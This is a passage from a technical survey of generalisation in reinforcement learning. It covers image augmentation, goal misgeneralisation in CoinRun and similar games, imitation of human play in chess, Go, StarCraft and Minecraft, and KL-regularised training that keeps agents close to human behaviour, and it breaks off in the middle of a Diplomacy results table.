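Colour raises a similar problem. In the maze where agents trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, training on grey images would presumably push an agent towards the line. This is an improvement only if the designer cared about shape. The choice of augmentation therefore partly resolves an ambiguity in the reward, and the designer has to know whether colour or shape matters to choose correctly.

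*Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Zhang and Guo, 2021) presents a method that searches during training for the small change to each image that most reduces the policy's training objective, then trains on the altered image with the original action and reward. It did better than plain PPO on four Procgen games. The method assumes that a small change to the image leaves the right action unchanged. That is usually reasonable for a few pixels in a video game, but less safe in Go, where one extra stone can decide a ladder on the other side of the board.

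Researchers still rely on these methods. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, calls augmentation a fundamental technique and cites DrAC's penalties as a way to make features insensitive to noise. For depth cameras, it recommends imitating real defects such as distortion and calibration errors. *VIGOR* (2026) uses agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and applies consistency constraints to these predictions as well as to the part of the network that processes the image.

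*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains agents in one fixed environment and tests them with new colours and more complex backgrounds. Half of the training batches use random convolution and half use random overlay, which blends another picture into the scene. Such a test can show that an agent ignores irrelevant details, but if the scenery changes while the task stays the same, it cannot show which goal the agent has learned.

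### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent can close the generalisation gap that Cobbe and colleagues measured and still have learned the wrong rule, because their unseen levels also had the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network needed to close the gap, but it ignored the coin when they moved it.

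Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. In a capability failure, the agent instead gets stuck or runs into an enemy. They argue that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can deliberately bring about bad outcomes, while an incapable one only causes accidents.

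Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$, either that the agent is heading for some goal or that it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a simple grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a path that led to the goal's old location, and about 7% to a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

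Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level it ran past the coin, then kept jumping up and down at the far end. Langosco and colleagues controlled for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

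They also tested whether the policy followed the value estimate by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases. Correcting either the policy or the value estimate may therefore leave the other wrong.

In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than just as a step towards the reward, probably in part because it came across keys more often than it received the reward.

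Langosco and colleagues expect proxies for the intended goal to be easier to learn than the goal itself, often because they use simpler features. If so, regularisation could make an agent more likely to learn the proxy. When two rules earn the same reward in training, a penalty on complexity favours the simpler one, and in CoinRun that may well be "move right".

### How many exceptions does training need?

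In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, and that moving it in more levels reduced the error further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

In some games, 2% is not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the error persisted until the share reached about 10% in both the maze where the cheese is usually in a corner and their version of the keys-and-chests game. In a third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough. Much longer training helped only slightly in that game.

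Choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, reduced the share of distinguishing levels needed. In the corner maze, every version of this method tested worked when that share was 1%. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. This version made small edits to high-regret levels, so variants of a rare level could soon make up much of the training.

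But this version calculated the best achievable score exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. When the method instead estimated that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The agent seldom did well by luck on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done on them.

These experiments also had an advantage over seeding ring positions in Go, because going to the coin is one simple rule that works wherever the coin is, whereas training KataGo on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others.

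### Goals that persist from earlier training

The order in which an agent learns tasks can also affect its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to find a second object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs.

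The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two objects in training. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and assumed that the agent's preference between two objects depended on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

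Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem and the red line. Both groups used convolutional networks and PPO, so the preference may depend on the particular shapes and colours. Brown and Young found large differences even between shapes, and crosses had the strongest effect.

Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second round of training. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent also learned less about the second object's new feature. Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which training raises the value of the current goal only until the agent pursues it reliably. Each feature's share of the increase depends on how noticeable the feature is.

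Suppose a goal needs a total value of 5, and shape gets four fifths of any increase while colour gets the rest. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already contributes 1, so the total must rise by only 4. "Ring" gains 3.2 and "red" gains 0.8. The agent values a black cross at 4 and a black ring at 3.2, so it prefers the cross even though it most recently trained on a ring.

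The full model has 57 parameters in total, covering all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds fairly well. However, a version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. The experiments used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

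## What does an agent retain from human games?

Habits copied from people might persist through later training, as the first goals of Brown and Young's agents partly did. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A developer collects situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that people took in them, then trains a policy to give those actions high probability by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

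Learning by imitating human games needs no reward or exploration. The agent can learn in days what people took years to work out, but it also copies their mistakes, because the training objective doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

### How small errors compound

An agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder for an image classifier. If a driving policy trained on recordings of careful drivers drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches situations those drivers rarely got into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its training data.

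Suppose a task has $H$ steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the policy differs from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert reaches. According to a classical result that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates, the policy's expected loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, $\varepsilon H^2$ is 25. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon H$, or 0.5.

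The larger figure is possible because the 1% is an average. A policy that errs half the time on the first step, and never again while it stays on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps. If it never recovers from that first mistake, half of all attempts lose all 50 points, for an average loss of 25. If the policy instead had a 1% chance of error at every step, and still never recovered, the average loss would be about 11.

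*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in every task, even if it can consult the expert during training. Some tasks contain mistakes that nobody can undo. In many others, a learner can do much better if it finds out how to recover from its mistakes.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. The developer trains a policy on the expert's records and lets it act. The policy gets into situations that the expert would have avoided, and the expert labels each with the right action. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018)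 explains that the expert can also take some of the actions during data collection, which keeps a poor early policy from getting too far from situations the expert would encounter.

The policy learns from the new data how to recover from mistakes. If one wrong action followed by expert play never adds more than $u$ to the loss, the expected loss is at most about $u\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. In the example above, with $u = 2$, the bound falls from 25 to 1. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound returns to $\varepsilon H^2$.

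*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in new situations the agent reaches. A file of old Go games only contains moves for the positions in those games. AlphaZero's training uses tree search as the expert instead, but the search may choose the wrong move in a position with a large ring of stones.

### Programs that imitate chess players

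Chess is convenient for testing imitation because online servers have recorded billions of human moves, along with the players' ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presented nine networks called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900 on Lichess. Maia's design came from AlphaZero, but it learned from human games instead of self-play and did no tree search.

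The researchers then measured how often each network predicted the move a person had played. They left out the first few moves of each game, which many players have memorised, and moves made with little time left. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of the moves, depending on the network and the players. Each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

Strong engines did worse at predicting human moves. Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, matched 33% to 41% of them, and Leela Chess Zero matched 46% at most. Weakening the engines didn't make their play more human. The versions of Stockfish that searched deepest predicted moves best at almost every skill level, even for players much weaker than the engine. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900.

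Adding tree search to Maia lowered the rate at which it matched human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it each player's previous six moves raised the rate by about 3 points.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts the next move from the sequence of earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word. Maia-3, the newest, uses the chess transformer by Monroe and colleagues, who compared all these programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games.

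| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Six years of work raised the move-matching rate by only 5.5 percentage points. Nobody knows how much further it can rise, but it cannot reach 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Allie searches for longer when a person would probably think for longer. This search improved the rate very slightly, so search need not make a program play less like a human.

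### KataGo's human-trained network

The KataGo project released a similar network for Go in July 2024. Its inputs include the player's rank and, for professional games, the year. According to the announcement in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, it can imitate professional play from as far back as 1800. Its predictions for one early corner invasion change sharply between 2017 and 2018, when professionals began to copy AlphaZero's openings.

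The KataGo release notes show the network's predictions for one position at three ranks. At 20 kyu, a beginner's level, it predicts that Black will simply follow White's last move. At 1 dan it predicts moves that show some feeling for good local shape, and at 9 dan it predicts a move at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured the network's accuracy on four groups of strong players.

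| Players | Moves matched by the human-trained network |
|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5 to 6 dan | 52.3% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 53.5% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 52.1% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 55.5% |

An ordinary KataGo search matches these players much less often. Carlson's breakdown of the professional games implies that players chose the search's top move about 33% of the time in 2014–15 and 36% in 2025. His search used a small, old KataGo network. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stronger network with 400 visits and found that it matched strong amateurs 39.5% of the time in undecided middle-game positions. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap of well over 10 points is similar to the one between Maia and Stockfish.

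The rank setting captures real differences between players. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) used the network to work out a player's rank from the moves alone. The method calculated the probability the network assigned to the player's moves at each rank setting, then combined these probabilities with two other measures of strength. Given 20 games, it put players in the right one of 11 rank groups 91.7% of the time. Without the human-trained network's probabilities, accuracy fell to 86.4%. Settings around 1 dan were better than higher ones at telling very strong players apart, because the best players' moves are so unlikely for a 1 dan.

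### AlphaGo's training stages

A policy that predicts human moves can also be the starting point for a stronger policy. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained it in three main stages.

| Stage | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
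| Human-trained policy | 30 million positions from games on the KGS server | Predicted 57.0% of moves in unseen positions |
| Reinforcement learning policy | Games against earlier versions of itself | Beat the human-trained policy in more than 80% of games |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | Mean squared error of 0.234 on unseen positions |

The best earlier network had predicted 44.4% of human moves. Small gains in this accuracy made the whole program much stronger.

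In the second stage, the new policy started with exactly the weights of the human-trained one. The program played to the end of a game and then changed the weights $\rho$ in the direction

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, whether or not it mattered. Over many games, the good moves win out. Without any search, the resulting policy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. An earlier network that had only imitated people won 11%.

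AlphaGo's value network overfitted when trained on complete human games. Each game has a couple of hundred positions, and successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When each training position came from a separate self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

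Silver and colleagues guided the search with the policy trained on human games. It worked better there than the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. The value network, however, gave better results when trained on games played by the stronger policy. The finished program, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, therefore learned which moves to examine directly from human games, but learned to judge positions mostly from self-play.

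### Where exploration from scratch fails

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games. An agent that plays Go at random still finishes its games, and one side always wins, so it can start learning at once. In other tasks, a random agent may almost never earn a reward.

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time. A game takes thousands of actions, and at each step there are about $10^{26}$ possible choices. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, an agent rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. They give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but building a few and using them clumsily makes the agent lose more often. The agent keeps using ground units because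 random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed before aircraft improve its results.

AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from recorded games. This imitation policy already rated above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then started from its weights. The agent received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy and, in some games, a reward for following a strategy taken from a recorded human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings.

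The tests of these parts used a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy's weights | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1400 |
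| The same, with human strategies as well | 1540 |

Without human data, the agent scored below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. More surprisingly, an agent that started from weights learned from human games and then trained by reinforcement learning scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the further gain came from continuing to use the human policy throughout training. The test used far less training than the full system, so an agent without human data might have caught up with more training.

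Minecraft is harder still in one respect, because most recordings of people playing it show the screen but not which keys they pressed. For *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key press and mouse movement. They used these data to train a network to infer the player's action at each point in a video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network also uses the frames that come afterwards. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy on the result by ordinary behaviour cloning.

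The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to gather wood, make simpler tools, mine and smelt iron, and finally make the pickaxe. They rewarded the agent for each item along the way. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward, while the best agent that started from the video-trained policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. As in StarCraft, this worked only with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Without the penalty, the agent could lose skills such as smelting before it needed them.

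In both games, people had already found the long sequences of actions that lead to a reward, so the agent had to refine them but didn't have to find them by accident.

### Replaying demonstrations throughout training

Another way to stop an agent from forgetting its demonstrations is to keep training on them. Hester and colleagues (2017) did this for 42 Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Their agent learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays well afterwards. It learns from random samples of a memory that holds both the human demonstrations and its own recent experience. As new experience arrives, the agent overwrites its oldest experience but never the demonstrations.

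Recorded play says nothing about the actions that the person did not take, so the network's estimates for those could be absurdly high. The researchers therefore added a loss that applies only to the demonstrations. If $a_E$ is the human's action, the loss is

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + m(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $m$ is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose a person moved left, and the network estimates 5.0 for left and 4.9 for right. The loss is 4.9 + 0.8 − 5.0, or 0.7, although the network already prefers left. It disappears only when left leads by at least 0.8.

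Over the first million steps, the agent scored better than a comparable agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games the agent ended up better than its best demonstration, so copying did not always limit it to human level. But the extra loss applies throughout training, so if the person made a poor choice in some situation, it keeps pulling the agent towards that choice even when another would earn more reward.

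### Do human habits survive long training?

Reinforcement learning can erase human preferences if nothing keeps the agent's policy close to human play. Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and that A wins half its games while B wins 51%. An imitation policy keeps the 60–40 split. Reinforcement learning maximises the average win rate, so given enough training, B's one-point advantage is enough to make the agent always play B. Even if both moves won equally often, chance results in the sampled games could shift the policy towards one of them, with nothing to restore the original split.

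AlphaGo is consistent with this, since its reinforcement learning policy evidently lost some of the human variety that made the imitation policy useful for search. The AlphaStar ratings are also consistent with it, although they measure strength, not resemblance to people. Neither test tracked specific human habits through training to see which lasted.

Human-like moves in a finished agent don't show that it retained them from human games, because good players tend to find the same good moves. ELF OpenGo learned Go entirely from self-play. Its ability to predict professional moves stopped improving after less than 10% of its training, while its playing strength kept rising (Facebook AI, 2019). A program can therefore develop most of its resemblance to professionals without seeing any of their games, and then improve in ways that professionals don't share.

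Human habits should last longest where reinforcement learning gives little or no feedback on them, in choices that don't affect the reward or in situations the agent seldom meets. Rare situations are the ones that matter for robustness, but human habits may not last there, because a neural network uses the same weights for every situation. Training on common positions also changes what the network does in rare ones, and nothing checks whether the change is an improvement.

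An agent can also retain a habit only if it learned that habit from the human games. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on a million human games still lost most of the ring positions it faced, so reinforcement learning from that network would have had little skill with rings to preserve.

### Does copying moves transfer the concepts?

A person who saves a threatened piece knows that it is threatened, but a network that predicts the same move might have learned only that people tend to move pieces in similar positions. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge inside Maia-2. They listed 172 chess concepts that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the answer from the network's internal numbers.

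The probes were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same whether Maia-2 was imitating a beginner or an expert, although its moves did change. In more than a million positions, selected because Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones, the low-rated settings failed to deal with the relevant concept 94% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into move probabilities. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on the internal numbers at the highest rating. So even when Maia-2 played like a beginner, its internal numbers contained most of the information needed for the better move, but that information had little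 influence on the choice.

This is good evidence that predicting human moves can teach a network the concepts behind them. Detecting threats helps a network predict the moves of both beginners and experts, because much of the difference between them is whether they notice a threat. However, the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, so some of the knowledge had to be there. A layer retrained for one concept also generally did worse than the original on positions that depended on a different concept. All 172 concepts describe the current board rather than plans several moves long.

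Longer calculation seems to transfer less well. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 uses deeper layers when it imitates stronger players, and compares this with the finding that human experts plan further ahead. But a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of calculation. According to the KataGo release notes, the human-trained network's output is like a top player's first instinct, before any reading ahead, so it will be less accurate for strong players.

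To test what the imitation network was missing, Carlson gave a small additional network both its predictions and the results of an engine's search. For chess players rated above 3000 in fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. In Go, the search results improved predictions for professionals by about 2%, measured by logarithmic loss, and made no measurable difference for amateurs. This contrast is uncertain because he ran the search differently for the two groups. The gain for professionals came from positions where they had played the move the search preferred, and it was largest where the search had refuted the imitation network's first choice. Players are likely to find the moves in those positions by working them out.

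A record of human games contains the players' moves but not the reasoning behind them. A Go player who has never lost a large ring of stones can still count its liberties, having learned how from a teacher or worked it out from the rules. A network trained only on the moves receives neither the instruction nor the rules.

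## Can a penalty hold a policy near human play while it improves?

In AlphaStar's tests, agents that started from a policy trained on human play did much better when they were also penalised throughout training for moving away from it. Researchers have since used similar penalties in board games, card games and simulated traffic to train agents that are stronger than pure imitators but still behave much as people do. The result depends on how heavy the penalty is, and on whether the human-trained policy or the agent's own value estimate is the better guide to good actions.

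### The objective and its solution

Take a single decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action $a$, and let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the anchor policy gives that action. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and when it is very large, the agent copies the anchor.

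The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\mu$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$Q(a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

Only $Q(a)$, $\pi(a)$ and $\tau(a)$ differ from one action to another, so $\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ equals $Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant. Hence

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\,\exp(Q(b)/\lambda)$$

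For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

An action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks. For any other pair of actions, *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the solution as a ratio:

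$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)-Q(b)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Errors in the value estimates therefore affect the odds of choosing an action exponentially. If the agent overestimates an action's value by 0.5, the odds of choosing it are multiplied by 1.65 when $\lambda = 1$ and by 148 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

The penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the anchor. It is zero when the policy copies the anchor, so any departure must raise the estimated value by at least the size of the penalty. The KL divergence from the anchor therefore cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates, divided by $\lambda$.

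### A worked example

Suppose people choose between three moves, and values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

| Move | People's probability | Estimated value | Policy with λ = 1 | Policy with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.236 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.499 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent plays almost exactly as people do, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it plays C half the time, even though people hardly ever choose it.

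If C is worth the estimated 0.9, the weak penalty is much better, with the agent averaging 0.68, compared with 0.44 under the strong penalty and 0.43 for people. But if the estimate is wrong and C is worth −0.9, because people avoid it for a good reason that the agent has not learned, the agent averages −0.22 under the weak penalty and 0.41 under the strong one, while people average 0.42. The formula gives the same policy in both cases because it uses only the estimate. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how far to trust the agent's estimates where they disagree with people.

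Some methods penalise the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \Vert \pi)$. This weights each move by how often people play it, so the penalty rises sharply when the agent drops a common human move but only slightly when it adds a rare one. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the three probabilities become about 0.14, 0.07 and 0.79. The strong penalty gives nearly the same policy as before, so the direction matters mainly when the penalty is weak. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \tau)$ as the usual choice for a fixed anchor, but reverses it to train a chess network. Its anchor is a strong network that learned from search, so staying near it does not mean playing like a person.

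### Chess and Go

The tree search in AlphaZero already contains a penalty of this kind. At each position $s$, the search next explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has already tried move $a$, and $\tau$ is the network's policy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, build on an earlier proof that the resulting move probabilities approximately maximise value minus a multiple of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \Vert \pi)$. For a fixed number of visits, the constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. In AlphaZero, $\tau$ comes from self-play. If $\tau$ comes from human games instead, the search improves on human play while staying near it.

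Jacob and colleagues tried this in chess with three of the Maia networks, and in Go with a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The search examined only 50 positions per move. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the move a person had played. The standard errors are about 0.1 points or less.

| Players | Network alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
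|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search made the programs slightly more human-like, but letting the search move too far from the human policy made them less so. Search had seemed to make Maia a worse imitator in an earlier test because that test used a standard engine's settings, which suit strong play and let the search move too far. Stronger players' moves were also easier to predict with a weaker penalty, presumably because those players calculate more.

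The gain in strength was much larger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network alone. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. The network alone was a fairly easy opponent, because it drew its moves at random from its policy and so sometimes played a poor move that the policy had given a low probability. Still, the strongest Maia network, which relies on imitation alone, plays hundreds of Elo points below the 1900-rated players it imitates. This kind of search could bring it closer to their strength, though Jacob and colleagues did not test that against people.

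Ordinary search without a human anchor is much stronger, but Carlson's comparison showed that it plays far less like a person. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, players can now combine the two approaches by loading the human-trained network alongside KataGo's normal one and biasing the program's analysis towards sequences that people would play.

### Why conventions matter more when players cooperate

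In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, whatever one player gains the other loses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why an agent can do without human data in such games. Sound self-play methods converge on a minimax equilibrium, a strategy that in a balanced game doesn't lose on average against any opponent, however unusual, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play. This guarantee holds only once training has reached the equilibrium, and KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a very strong program can still be far from it.

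In cooperative games, the guarantee fails even with unlimited computing power, because there may be many good ways to cooperate and people use only a few. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise. Agents that train only with each other can settle on either side. If they settle on the left, they score 1 with each other but 0 with people who keep right.

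An anchor policy can determine which side the agents choose. Suppose people keep right 99% of the time. At the start of training, the agents choose sides at random, so both sides have the same estimated value and the formula returns the human policy. The agents then start keeping right, which makes keeping right more valuable, so they continue to do it. But a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ would not move agents that had already settled on the left. For them, the left is worth 1 more than the right, which outweighs the human preference and gives odds of about 222 to 1 in favour of the left. The right would become more likely only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.22. In games like this, it helps to apply the penalty from the start of training.

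### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players write their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support its owner's other units or another player's. Attacks usually need this support, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

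DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did well against copies of itself but badly against other players.

Ordinary tree search doesn't work when everyone moves at once. Jacob and colleagues therefore had their program consider up to 30 likely actions for each player and repeatedly adjust all seven policies in response to one another. After $t-1$ rounds, Bakhtin and colleagues write the next policy as

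$$\pi^{t}(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

Here $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average value that action $a$ would have earned so far against the other players' choices, and $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Once $\kappa$ is negligible, this is the solution derived above.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, Jacob and colleagues' program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted human orders better than search without a penalty did, and scored slightly more against a mixed group of eight programs (32.9% compared with 31.3%). Each score has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference in strength could be due to chance, but the improvement in predicting people is clearer. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not predict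 people better than imitation alone.

Bakhtin and colleagues also built the penalty into training, producing an agent called Diplodocus. During the search, they drew each player's $\lambda$ at random from a range, to represent a population in which some players follow human habits closely and others calculate more. Diplodocus itself played with a very low $\lambda$, so it modelled the other players as fairly human while the penalty only weakly restricted its own responses. On the first turn it used a larger $\lambda$ to make its openings more human.

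The researchers tested two versions in 200 anonymous games, each with one program and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. The researchers also tested DORA and an agent called BRBot, which had trained to play as well as possible against the imitation policy. Seven equally good players would each score about 14%.

| Agent | Score against other programs | Score against people | Rank among 43 regular participants |
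|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger penalty in training) | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
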